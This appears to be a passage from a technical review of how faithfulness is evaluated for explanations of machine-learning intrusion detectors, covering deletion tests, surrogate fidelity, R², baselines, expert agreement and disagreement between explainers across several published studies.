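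Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail check. As Kalakoti and colleagues describe it in their results, the tester adds features in order of importance and watches the detector's probability, which should never fall:

f(x[S₀]) ≤ f(x[S₁]) ≤ … ≤ f(x).

The result for a dataset is the percentage of alerts that pass. The printed formula is different because it compares attributions and score changes between two separate inputs, which leaves some doubt about what the software computed.

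Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because all three orders in the time-to-live table pass, including the one that puts the only useful feature last. But a correct explanation fails if any feature pushes the score towards benign, because restoring that feature lowers the score.

### Surrogate fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity for a surrogate that outputs labels is the share of flows on which it agrees with the detector. If the detector labels 99 percent of flows benign, a surrogate that labels every flow benign agrees on 99 percent but explains none of the alerts. Agreement on the flows that raised alerts is more informative.

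Dasgupta and colleagues instead measure a surrogate tree's faithfulness by how often two flows in the same leaf get the same label from the detector. If the detector calls 90 percent of a leaf's flows attacks, the tree can agree with it on 90 percent of them by labeling the whole leaf as attacks, but two random flows from the leaf get the same label only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time.

Another method compares the surrogate's outputs with the model's on inputs close to a single alert. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) measures the share of altered copies of an input for which the surrogate's output is within a chosen tolerance of the model's. A wide tolerance can make any surrogate look more faithful than it is.

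For numerical outputs, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

where g is the surrogate and f̄ is the detector's average output. An R² of 1 is a perfect match. An R² of 0 means that the surrogate's squared errors are as large as those of a constant that always returned f̄. A negative R² means that they are larger, so anyone wanting to predict the detector's score would do better to ignore the surrogate and guess the average. Despite the name, R² is not the square of anything here and has no lower limit. An ordinary linear regression with an intercept cannot have a negative R² on the data that it was fitted to, but it can on new flows, or if the fit used weights that the R² calculation leaves out.

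R² can be negative even when the surrogate's errors are small. Suppose the detector scores two nearby flows 0.96 and 0.98, and the surrogate scores both 0.95. The squared errors add up to 0.001 and the squared deviations from the detector's average score add up to 0.0002, so R² is −4, although the surrogate was never off by more than 0.03. This can easily happen deep inside the region that the detector treats as an attack, where its score barely changes. The surrogate is then close to the detector's score but useless for explaining the differences between flows, so studies should report the size of the errors alongside R².

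### Two features that can stand in for each other

Suppose a detector returns 1 if either the packet rate or the number of failed connections is high, and 0 otherwise. In an alert where both are high, replacing either one with a low value leaves the score at 1, because the other is still high. Replacing both with low values reduces the score to 0.

An explanation that gives each of the two features 0.5 is correct, and the Shapley calculation returns these values when both features are low in the baseline. The explanation would fail a test that deletes one feature at a time, because deleting either feature alone seems to have no effect.

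The number of features replaced at once therefore changes the result. The table gives the faithfulness correlation for this alert when the flow also has two features that the detector ignores. The second column is for the correct explanation, and the third is for one that wrongly attributes the alert entirely to the packet rate.

| Features replaced at once | Rate 0.5, failures 0.5 | Rate 1, failures 0 |
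|---|---|---|
| 1 | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 |

Replacing one feature at a time never changes the score, so the correlation can't be calculated. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give conflicting results for a list containing only the packet rate, which has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0.

Redundancy is probably common in intrusion detection. Kitsune computes the same statistics over five time windows, so a burst of traffic will raise several of them together. Dhanuka and Rastogi expect the same problem in their graphs, where either of two edges may be enough to trigger an alert and an explainer may pick one arbitrarily. Testing features in pairs helps, but Kitsune's 115 statistics make 6,555 pairs, and detecting three interchangeable features would require testing 246,905 triples.

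The opposite error occurs when a detector requires two features together, like the one that required both a high packet rate and a SYN flag. Deleting either feature removes the whole score of 1, so single deletions credit each feature with 1, for a total of 2.

### Replacement values and retraining

A deletion test replaces each deleted feature with something else, and the choice of replacement can determine which explainer scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the deletion ranking changed with the replacement. They also proved that this happens for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For such a model, Integrated Gradients is among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the replacement is zero, but the plain gradient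 scores best when random noise is added to the features instead.

The way a test alters features can change which one it ranks as more important. For example, a linear model might have one feature with weight 2 and value 0.1, and another with weight 0.5 and value 3. Setting them to zero lowers the score by 0.2 and 1.5 respectively, so the second matters more. Adding 0.5 to each, the average of noise drawn between 0 and 1, raises the score by 1 and 0.25, so the first matters more. Both rankings are valid. An explainer whose baseline matches the test's replacement value has an advantage, so a comparison between explainers should use several replacements.

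Insertion rankings were steadier in the same experiments, but this was because 80 percent of the insertion score came from images very unlike real ones. Replacing part of a flow can likewise create a record that no network could produce, and the detector's score may then fall because the record is strange.

A model tested with features missing may lose accuracy only because it was trained with those features present. Retraining is one way to avoid this problem. In ROAR, a procedure Sarpong and Commey describe, researchers remove the explanation's top-ranked features from the whole dataset, train a new model on what is left, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained without the same number of random features. A larger loss of accuracy from removing the top-ranked features is evidence that the explanation is faithful.

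ROAR measures the accuracy of a model retrained without the removed features, not of the detector that raised the alert. If the port and the time-to-live always change together in the training data, a model retrained without the time-to-live will use the port and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then count an explanation that names the time-to-live as a failure, even if the original detector relied on it. Retraining shows whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, which is useful to know before repairing a detector, but it does not show what the original detector computed.

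Researchers can also test the explainer with less computation, by replacing the model's weights with random numbers and checking whether the attributions change. If they don't, the explainer was not describing the model. Some methods for explaining image models have failed this check, which Sarpong and Commey call necessary but insufficient.

### Why good measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues built a four-feature model with a score of 20, for which a different explanation ranks highest on each of three measures. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The first explanation consists of exactly those numbers. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each explanation's top two features.

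| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation does not specify exactly what it claims. For example, a list of two features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Each measure tests one of these readings, so measures can disagree without any measurement error. Sarpong and Commey draw a more cautious conclusion from earlier evidence that popular measures correlate weakly with one another. They advise researchers to use several measures and report the disagreements.

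The way an explanation of an intrusion alert will be used often suggests which measure of faithfulness fits. An engineer who wants to turn the explanation into a filtering rule needs good sufficiency, because the rule will use only the listed features. An analyst's question about what set off the alert is closer to what comprehensiveness measures. Reporting several measures is still sensible when the same explanation goes to both the engineer and the analyst.

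### Completeness, efficiency and robustness

Warnecke and colleagues proposed criteria that distinguish security from other uses of explanation. They tested six explainers on detectors of Android malware, malicious PDF files and vulnerable source code, but not on an intrusion detector. Their criteria include descriptive accuracy and sparsity, the concentration of attributions near zero, which matters because an analyst can follow up only a few features. They also include stability over repeated runs and three other requirements.

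An explainer is complete, in their sense, if it can produce a meaningful explanation for every possible input. LIME and SHAP can fail when too few of the altered copies change the detector's label. Among the benign apps in one Android dataset, only 31 percent had even 5 percent of their copies classified as malicious, and for one such app SHAP returned nothing but zeros. (Sarpong and Commey use "completeness" for something else, the sum property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.)

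An explanation method is efficient if it doesn't delay an expert's usual work. Warnecke and colleagues set no time limit because that work varies, but they give LEMNA, an explainer designed for security, as an example of a method that is too slow. It needed about an hour for an app with 530,000 features.

An explainer is robust if an attacker cannot separate the explanation from the prediction by making small changes to the input. Published attacks have done this to several methods. Another attack exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP test a detector on altered copies of the input that look unlike real data. Someone who controls the detector can send those copies to a second, innocent-looking model, so that the explainer describes that model instead of the one making the real predictions. Warnecke and colleagues rated none of the six explainers robust, but noted that the attacks need access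 to parts of the system and would be harder on features that are not continuous.

Completeness and robustness are relevant to faithfulness, but efficiency is not. An explainer can have a good average deletion score over thousands of flows and still fail on a handful, and an attacker would try to produce those flows.

### Detectors with known rules

A neural network does not by itself determine one correct set of attributions, because attributions also depend on the choice of baseline and on how credit is shared between features that act together. Kalakoti and colleagues call the five features their analysts picked "ground truth", but agreement with those features measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

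The exception is a detector with a hand-written rule, like the one that fires on a high packet rate or many failed connections. The rule shows that all other features should get no credit, but how to divide the credit between these two still depends on the baseline.

Researchers can test explainers on a more realistic detector by planting a shortcut in its training data. In the version Sarpong and Commey describe for text, researchers insert a known shortcut, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the explainer ranks it near the top. For network traffic, a researcher could give every attack flow in the training set the same unusual time-to-live. Verification matters because a detector with enough other evidence might ignore the shortcut, and the explainer would then be right to leave it out.

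According to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), results from planted shortcuts do not generalize to other models and datasets, because faithfulness depends on both. An explainer that misses the planted time-to-live shortcut has failed on a case with a known answer, but even if it finds that shortcut, it may still miss a subtler one in a deployed detector.

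## How do explanation methods score when tested on intrusion detectors?

### Four explainers on real alerts

Over 60 days in early 2022, the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology collected Suricata alerts involving 4,401 of the university's hosts and 45,339 others. A clustering program grouped the alerts and marked unusual groups as outliers. People labelled each group "important" or "irrelevant". Irrelevant groups included false alarms and routine scans for old vulnerabilities. Kalakoti and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, to predict these labels. The LSTM therefore prioritises alerts already raised by Suricata's signatures rather than looking for attacks in the traffic itself. It labelled 3,985 of 4,000 test groups correctly. About half of those groups were important, a far larger share than an analyst would see at work.

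Kalakoti and colleagues then scored four explainers on 2,000 test alerts. In the table, the numbers in parentheses are standard deviations. Max sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation between an alert and its close neighbours, so lower scores are better. The last column compares each explainer's top five features with five that the centre's analysts had chosen.

| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Max sensitivity | Share of analysts' features in top five |
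|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 (0.18) | 60% | 0.36 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 (0.29) | 64% | 0.02 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 (0.38) | 74% | 0.18 | 34% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 (0.27) | 78% | 0.0008 | 68% |

DeepLIFT scored best on every measure, but the order of the other three methods depends on the measure. Integrated Gradients has the worst correlation but the second-best monotonicity. The standard deviation of its correlation is twice the mean, so the correlation was probably negative for many alerts. Kalakoti and colleagues did not score random attributions for comparison. Random attributions would average a correlation near 0, but it is unknown how many alerts would pass the monotonicity check by chance.

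The size of DeepLIFT's lead is harder to interpret. Kalakoti and colleagues ran SHAP with DeepExplainer, which builds on DeepLIFT but averages over several background records. One method scored 0.40 and the other 0.76, a large gap for such similar methods. Different baselines could account for much of the gap, but Kalakoti and colleagues do not report the baselines they gave the explainers or the values they substituted for deleted features. If DeepLIFT's baseline matched the test's replacement values, DeepLIFT had the kind of advantage that Picard and colleagues found with images.

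The explainers rank differently on other detectors. For networks of connected devices, *Federated Learning of Explainable AI(FedXAI) for deep learning-based intrusion detection* (2025) reports that SHAP did better than LIME and Integrated Gradients on measures that included faithfulness and monotonicity. On the Tallinn alerts, SHAP was slightly behind LIME on the correlation and well behind Integrated Gradients on monotonicity. DeepLIFT is a reasonable explainer to try on a similar LSTM, but an engineer with another detector would have to repeat the comparison.

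An earlier benchmark, E-XAI (2024), covered more detectors with fewer explainers. Arreche, Guntur and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to seven models and three network datasets, and scored the explainers on the six criteria that Warnecke and colleagues had used for other security tasks. They concluded that the explainers need improvement on all six before production use. Of the six, only descriptive accuracy directly tests whether the detector relied on the features listed. In a follow-up on white-box methods, Arreche and Abdallah compute it by removing the top features during both training and testing. This makes it a retraining test like ROAR, and it shares ROAR's weakness that the new model may find substitutes for the missing features.

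### When the explainer optimises what the test measures

PROVEX, by Dhanuka and Rastogi, explains alerts from KAIROS, a neural network that monitors activity on one computer. KAIROS reads a graph whose edges are events, such as a process writing to a file, and predicts each event's type from earlier activity. Events it predicts badly get high anomaly scores, and KAIROS raises an alert when enough of them accumulate around the same processes and files over successive 15-minute windows. Dhanuka and Rastogi tested the explanations on a single attack, recorded on 6 April 2018 in data from the US defence research agency DARPA. The records held 118,635 events, of which 10,833 scored above the threshold for suspicion.

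PROVEX's headline results are a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15 (lower is better) for GNNExplainer, one of its three explainers. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights until the model makes nearly the same prediction from the weighted graph as from the full one. Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted edges alone preserve the prediction, which is almost exactly what GNNExplainer has already optimised. A poor sufficiency score would mean the optimisation had failed, but a good one is weak evidence that these edges, rather than some other set, mattered to the prediction. The comprehensiveness score would be better evidence because GNNExplainer does not directly optimise it, but it is unclear what the 0.82 means.

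It is unclear how well these methods explain KAIROS's alerts, because Dhanuka and Rastogi set GNNExplainer to explain the true type of each event. KAIROS finds an event suspicious because it gave the true type a low probability. Edges that support the true type make the event look normal, so highlighting them comes close to explaining why there should have been no alert. VA-TGExplainer, which samples many sets of weights to show how uncertain they are, has the same problem, since its formula rewards weights that make the true type more likely.

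The numbers point to the same difficulty. Dhanuka and Rastogi define comprehensiveness in one place as a drop in the anomaly score and in another as a drop in the model's probability. Their threshold for a suspicious event is a loss of 5.016. If that loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true type, a suspicious event's true type had a probability of at most

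e^(−5.016) ≈ 0.007.

No deletion can lower a probability of 0.007 by 0.82, so the reported figure must refer to the anomaly score, the probability of another event type, or events that were not suspicious.

The third explainer, GraphMask, searches for a few edges that keep the anomaly score near its original value, which is closer to explaining the alert. In a smaller but more convincing experiment in the same work, Dhanuka and Rastogi removed edges one at a time and reran KAIROS.

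| Removed edge | GraphMask score | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell writes a file to a temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell contacts an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Login service writes to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Scheduler writes a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

Deleting edges is a fairer test than the sufficiency score, because GraphMask was optimised for keeping edges, not removing them. The two low-ranked edges also serve as a simple control. Still, the three large drops add up to 171 percent, so the edges' effects overlap and no single percentage is that edge's share of the score. Part of each drop may also be arithmetic, because deleting a suspicious event can remove its own contribution to the window's total. Removing any high-scoring event would then lower the total, however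 GraphMask had ranked it. A good control would be to delete other high-scoring events that GraphMask had ranked low, but Dhanuka and Rastogi identify none in the table.

### Random controls and weaker detectors

*NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) included stronger controls. Its system rewrites computer log lines as short sentences that state who did what and how severe it was. A language model turns each sentence into 384 numbers, and the system averages these over a session, giving rare wording more weight. A set of decision trees then classifies the session as normal or anomalous. TreeSHAP can attribute that decision exactly, but only to the 384 numbers, which an analyst can't interpret. The system therefore uses another formula to convert those attributions into a ranking of the sentences. Because that formula is approximate, TreeSHAP's exactness doesn't guarantee that the ranking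 is faithful, so the ranking must be tested separately.

One study removed the top-ranked sentences from anomalous sessions and compared the effect with removing random or lowest-ranked sentences. On BGL, a collection of logs from a supercomputer, removing the top-ranked sentences lowered the anomaly probability by 0.547 on average. On HDFS, logs from a distributed file system, the average drop was 1.000, from about 1 to about 0. Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered the probability more than either control at every list length tested, from one sentence to fifteen.

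The insertion test better shows how much one sentence contributes. On BGL, restoring the top-ranked sentence raised the probability by 0.029 more than restoring a random one (95 percent confidence interval 0.013 to 0.046). On HDFS, the difference was 0.072 (0.066 to 0.079). The ranking is clearly better than chance, but the top sentence alone has little effect on the probability, and an analyst who read only that sentence would learn little about the decision.

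These results apply to sessions that the detector caught. Ndichu and colleagues left missed anomalies out of the BGL deletion test because their probability was already near zero and could hardly fall further. A more important limitation for intrusion detection is that BGL and HDFS record the behaviour of a supercomputer and a file system. Ndichu and colleagues' third dataset contains 2.65 million alerts from intrusion detection systems across eight attack scenarios, but they leave faithfulness tests on it to future work.

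Controls also matter when researchers compare detectors instead of explainers. *Auditing Explanation Faithfulness in Privacy-Preserving Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines detectors that several organisations train together, each using its own traffic records and sharing only the changes to the model. Differential privacy further protects the records by capping the influence of each one and adding random noise during training. The audit covered two datasets, two types of neural network and three levels of privacy. It tested three explainers: Integrated Gradients; GradientSHAP, which averages over randomly chosen baselines; and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a network's layers.

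Privacy made explanations more faithful in the study, contrary to its hypothesis and to earlier reports on images and text. Comprehensiveness rose, and so did the gap between removing the most relevant features first and removing the least relevant first. The increase was large, although smaller at the strictest privacy level, and it remained after adjusting for the detector's initial confidence.

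Privacy training had also made the detectors less accurate, so as a control, the researchers weakened detectors trained without privacy in three different ways until they were equally inaccurate. These detectors showed most of the same gain in faithfulness scores, possibly because a weaker detector relies on fewer features with fewer substitutes, so deleting a feature changes its output more. An engineer who chose the detector with the higher comprehensiveness could therefore end up with the worse one. Under privacy training, the F1 score on man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker secretly relays traffic between two parties, fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

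However, lower accuracy does not always raise the scores. When simulated attackers sent corrupted updates to the shared model and the updates were combined by ordinary averaging, detection performance fell from 0.83 to 0.20, and the gap between the two removal orders fell from 0.58 to 0.21. Methods of combining updates that limit the effect of extreme values preserved both. No simple correction for accuracy would therefore make faithfulness scores comparable between detectors, but comparing explainers on the same detector avoids the problem.

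### Does agreement with experts show faithfulness?

The Tallinn analysts chose five features: the signature's number, how many times a day it matches, how similar the alert group is to others, how common its signature is among them, and whether the clustering program marked it as an outlier. On average, DeepLIFT's top five contained 3.4 of these, and Integrated Gradients' top five contained 1.7. The model had roughly 40 features, so a random list of five would contain about 0.6. All four explainers therefore agreed with the analysts much more often than chance.

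Kalakoti and colleagues also measured the share of the total attribution that went to the analysts' features. DeepLIFT again had the highest mean, 0.78, but the standard deviation was 25. A share should lie between 0 and 1, but this one can go far outside that range when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. A few such alerts can dominate the mean, so the share of analysts' features in the top five is more trustworthy.

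An explainer that ignored the LSTM and printed the analysts' five features for every alert would score 100 percent on agreement with the analysts. Agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if there is some other reason to think the model relies on those features. In Tallinn there is a reason, because people labelled the training data, probably with features like these in mind, and the LSTM reproduces their labels almost perfectly. But this is an argument about the LSTM, not the explainer, and a deletion test of the five features would check more directly whether the LSTM relies on them.

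The attacks in the CIC-IDS2017 dataset are simulated, and their labels come from the simulation's schedule. Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, listed the features that should matter for each attack. They based the lists on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and its companion D3FEND, which covers defences. They then counted how many of SHAP's top five features were on the list for the relevant attack. The share was 30 percent for a deep neural network, 17 percent for a network that combines two other designs, and 9 percent for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

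The averages understate agreement somewhat, because the lists for two kinds of attack were empty and those attacks could only score zero. The random forest's result is still striking. Of its top 40 features, 11 percent were on the lists, so its top five were no more likely to be listed than features ranked much lower. SHAP may have misdescribed the forest, or it may have correctly shown that the forest relied on features no security expert would choose. The measure used by Alquliti and colleagues cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it never changes the detector's input. They treat closer agreement as better explanation quality, which may be right if quality means convenience for an analyst.

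NLLog's explanations did well on faithfulness but poorly on agreement with human labels. The deletion test showed that the detector depended heavily on the top-ranked sentences. But when Ndichu and colleagues compared the rankings with lines that people had marked as anomalous in the BGL logs, they found no marked line in the top five sentences of any session they checked. The median rank of the first marked line was eight. They explain that anomalies in these logs spread over many related lines. The check may have covered as few as ten sessions, since the reported percentages are all multiples of ten.

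Experts can also reject an explanation without knowing whether it is faithful. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained DeepLog, a detector that learns normal sequences of log events, and ran several explainers on one anomalous sequence. They showed the results to a security expert with over ten years' experience. Three explainers gave the most weight to the event that records the arrival of a block of data. The expert thought this event should not have been chosen and would have ranked a different one first. The expert's opinion is useful knowledge about the logs, but it does not show whether DeepLog relied on the event.

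In the same study, an expert on malicious PDF files said they would use only the explainers that put a particular image feature first and would discard the rest. An organisation that chose its explainer this way would select for plausibility and throw out the explanations that could reveal an unexpected shortcut. Bhusal and colleagues also warn against the opposite extreme of relying on numerical measures alone, which they argue can mislead because explainers may give high importance to irrelevant features. They recommend using both kinds of evaluation. This advice is sound if the two are used to answer different questions, since a feature that is irrelevant to the attack can still be highly relevant to the detector.

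### What small expert studies measured

Questionnaires record people's views of explanations, which are less direct evidence of how the detector works. In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh showed LIME explanations to nine people: three academics in cybersecurity and AI, three machine learning engineers, two frequent contributors to a programming forum, and a cybersecurity engineer. The detector selected 15 features with a random forest, then classified connections with a gradient boosting model, and was 99 percent accurate.

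Five of the nine evaluators considered the model reliable, and six said they could trust it based on the explanations. Four said the explanation of how the model works covered everything, three said it left some things out, and two wanted much more. These answers measure satisfaction and trust. The explanation listed five features with their weights, and the evaluators could not check whether changing those features would change the model's output. The four who found it complete may have been judging how well it answered their own questions.

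Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, surveyed 15 cybersecurity specialists in Bangladesh. The participants saw SHAP explanations for two neural networks trained on NSL-KDD, worked through a case, and rated the system's trustworthiness, reliability and usability on five-point scales. They also took a short personality test. The reported Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.90 for both the trust questions and the reliability questions. A high value means that the questionnaire captured a coherent opinion, but that opinion could still be mistaken.

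The survey illustrates the risk unusually well because its explanations had known technical problems. Ayan and colleagues say that incompatible software versions caused SHAP values with the wrong dimensions and errors in two of SHAP's procedures, which they tried to work around. The resulting charts still looked sensible, linking high rates of connection errors to denial of service as an expert would expect. Participants could judge whether such a chart made sense, but not whether the software had computed it correctly. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that the presence of an explanation is not evidence of reliability.

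### Accurate detectors that learned the wrong thing

Expert approval of an explanation is most misleading when the detector itself is at fault. In a mild case from Dhanuka and Rastogi's data, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless events after the attack had ended, and the explanations highlighted unusual system maintenance. An analyst would call maintenance a poor reason for an alert, but Dhanuka and Rastogi regard the explanations as an accurate account of an oversensitive detector.

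Jacobs and colleagues looked for such faults in published network security models whose code and data were public. Using the trees that TRUSTEE extracts, they identified three kinds of problem in accurate models. Some models had learned shortcuts, which are simple cues that separate the classes in one dataset but have little to do with the task. Some relied on spurious correlations, which hold in the training data for no lasting reason. Others failed on traffic unlike their training data.

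The tree comes with a trust report, which helps a person look for these problems. If a few features are enough to classify most of the records, the model has often found a shortcut, but the task may also be easy enough not to need machine learning. Someone who knows networks has to decide which is the case. The engineer can then delete the most important feature from the dataset, retrain the model, extract a new tree, and repeat. If accuracy stays high after several rounds, the data probably contain many shortcuts, and a detector that can't use one will use another.

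One confirmed fault is enough to show that a model cannot be trusted, but Jacobs and colleagues stress that a model may still be untrustworthy when none is found. Their requirements are in some tension, because they want TRUSTEE's rules to largely agree with experts' domain knowledge, yet a faithful rule for a model that has learned a shortcut should look wrong to an expert. The algorithm avoids this conflict in practice because it selects trees by their fidelity to the model and their agreement with one another, and experts read the result only afterwards.

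Public datasets make such faults likely. Jacobs and colleagues note that organisations rarely share real traffic because of privacy and commercial secrecy, so researchers depend on data that is synthetic, comes from small test networks, or has lost much of its detail to anonymisation. In UNSW-NB15, detectors can recognise attacks by the time-to-live, and the detector that Nadeem and colleagues trained on CTU-13 changed its verdict with a flow's start time. Later work audited the datasets themselves. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites one such audit, *Bad design smells in benchmark NIDS datasets* (2024), by Flood, Engelen and colleagues. Programmers use "smells" to mean signs of a deeper fault in a design.

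These flaws affect how to interpret comparisons such as the one by Alquliti and colleagues. Their random forest had the lowest agreement with security knowledge, and they rank its explanations last. If the forest had learned quirks of the simulated traffic in CIC-IDS2017, those explanations could be the most faithful of the three. A researcher could test this by replacing the odd features that SHAP ranked highest, replacing an equal number of random features as a control, and comparing how much the forest's output changes in each case.

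## Do explanation methods agree with each other and with their own earlier answers?

Comparing explanations with one another is quicker than running a deletion test, which requires replacement values, control runs and many extra queries to the detector. An engineer can explain the same alert with a second method, or run the same method again, and check whether the top features match. Warnecke and colleagues pointed out that if all explainers gave similar results, an engineer could use any suitable one. *Explainable AI for Forensic Analysis* (Hermosilla, Berríos and Allende-Cid, 2025) uses both comparisons, along with fidelity, to judge whether explanations of intrusion alerts could support legal evidence.

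### TRUSTEE and SHAP on four detectors

Kumar and Thing (2024, revised 2025) compared TRUSTEE's surrogate trees with SHAP on four published detectors. Kitsune and HorusEye both rely on autoencoders, but HorusEye monitors smart devices. ENIDrift updates itself as traffic changes, and HELAD combines an autoencoder with an LSTM. The explanations don't all describe the same kind of thing, since HELAD returned anomaly scores and ENIDrift worked on embeddings.

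Kitsune's full tree had a fidelity of 0.786, but its 133,377 nodes were far too many for anyone to read. Pruning cut it to 37 nodes, 18 of them yes-or-no questions, and fidelity fell only to 0.721. On CIC-IDS2017, pruning Kitsune's tree raised its fidelity from 0.843 to 0.919, which fits the argument by Jacobs and colleagues that small branches often reflect quirks of the training records. Pruning went too far for HorusEye, reducing its tree to a single node that uses no features and gives every record the same output.

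To compare the two methods, Kumar and Thing took the ten most important features in TRUSTEE's tree, T, and the ten most important according to SHAP, S, and computed

Agreement = |T ∩ S| / 10,

the share of features that appear on both lists. The score was 0.167 for Kitsune, 0.381 for HorusEye and 0.0 for ENIDrift. For comparison, two random lists of ten from Kitsune's 115 statistics would score 0.087 on average.

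HorusEye has the highest agreement score, but its tree has negative fidelity. An F1 score cannot be negative, so this must be an R², which means a constant guess would have matched HorusEye's outputs better than the tree did. The tree may use some of the right features badly, or the overlap may be a coincidence. Either way, a tree that fails to reproduce the detector's outputs provides little support for SHAP's explanation of them. ENIDrift's score is also uninformative, because its tree had only two splits, despite a respectable fidelity of 0.715. The tree could use at most two features, so the agreement could not have exceeded 0.2.

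Kumar and Thing also report an average of 0.167 for Kitsune, but the scores they quote for three subsets of the data, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, average 0.367. The reported average is right if the 0.6 is a misprint for 0.0, but if the 0.6 is correct, the apparent difference in agreement between Kitsune and HorusEye almost disappears.

### Six explainers on the same flows

Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Agree to disagree*, made a broader comparison and calculated how much agreement to expect by chance. They trained five detectors (a decision tree, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and two neural networks) on each of three datasets: one day of CIC-IDS2017, basic flow records from CIDDS-001, and traffic from connected devices in Edge-IIoTset. They removed addresses and ports, then kept ten features per dataset. Every detector had an F1 score above 0.96, so poor detection does not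 explain the disagreements.

The explainers were LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, saliency and Tree Interpreter. Saliency is the detector's gradient at the flow. Tree Interpreter adds up how much each split in a tree changes the prediction. Not every explainer works on every detector, which left 18 combinations to compare on 1,000 random flows from each dataset.

Two random lists of five features out of ten share 5 × 5 / 10 = 2.5 features on average, so three matches out of five is only slightly better than chance. Dietz and colleagues also counted how many features matched in order from the top, stopping at the first mismatch. Random lists score 0.113 on average by this count. Most pairs of explanations did at least as well as chance on the unordered count, but many did worse than chance on the ordered one because their top features differed.

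Agreement depended on the dataset. On CIDDS-001, SHAP, LIME and Tree Interpreter largely agreed with one another, as did the gradient-based methods, but the two groups often disagreed even on whether a feature raised or lowered the score. On CIC-IDS2017, explanations of similar detectors tended to agree. Nearly all of them gave the most weight to packet sizes, but some ranked the mean size first, others the maximum, and others the size in one direction only. An analyst would read these as roughly the same reason, although they count as different when agreement is measured by matching feature names. Agreement was highest on Edge-IIoTset, where a few features of one messaging protocol were enough to separate attacks from normal traffic.

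Some of these comparisons involve different detectors, so the explanations may disagree and still be correct. In LIME's explanations for one CIDDS-001 flow, the connection-reset flag supported one neural network's decision but counted strongly against the gradient boosting model's. Two detectors can reach the same label for different reasons, and faithful explanations should then differ.

### When disagreement is informative

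SHAP and DeepLIFT disagreed on CIDDS-001, which is odd because Dietz and colleagues ran SHAP for neural networks with DeepExplainer, a method that builds on DeepLIFT. Across the flows they tested on the simpler neural network, SHAP ranked the SYN flag first, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients gave the top rank to the indicator for TCP, the most common transport protocol.

Different baselines could produce this result. Suppose a detector's score is 1.0 × TCP + 0.8 × SYN, where each feature is 1 or 0, and both are 1 for the flow being explained. In the background records, 80 percent of flows use TCP and 30 percent have the SYN flag set.

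| Baseline | Attribution to TCP | Attribution to SYN |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of the background records | 0.2 | 0.56 |

TCP ranks first with the zero baseline but second with the average baseline, because most flows use TCP and it does little to distinguish this one. The sign of an attribution can also change. If a feature has a weight of 1, a value of 0.2 and an average of 0.5, its attribution is +0.2 with the zero baseline and −0.3 with the average baseline. Dietz and colleagues mention a zero vector as an example of a baseline for Integrated Gradients but do not report which baselines they used, so this explanation is likely but not established.

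Disagreement is therefore informative only if the methods explain the same output of the same detector with the same baseline. One method might explain the probability of an attack and another the label. Methods can also differ in scope, as when SHAP explains a single alert and TRUSTEE explains the detector's behaviour over a whole dataset. Averaging SHAP's attributions over many flows only partly removes this difference.

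When two methods explain the same output against the same baseline, the meaning of a disagreement depends on what each method is supposed to calculate. KernelSHAP and an exact Shapley calculation are supposed to return the same numbers, so a large difference means KernelSHAP used too few samples or one program has a bug. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are different quantities, so both can be correct when they differ. But they always coincide for a linear score, so a difference means the detector is nonlinear between the baseline and the alert. An engineer who sees such a difference should test the features in groups as well as individually.

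Explanation methods often disagree outside security too. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, since each method defines importance differently. This is persuasive when both methods accurately compute importance as they define it, but a method that miscalculates its own measure is still wrong.

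### Does removing features help?

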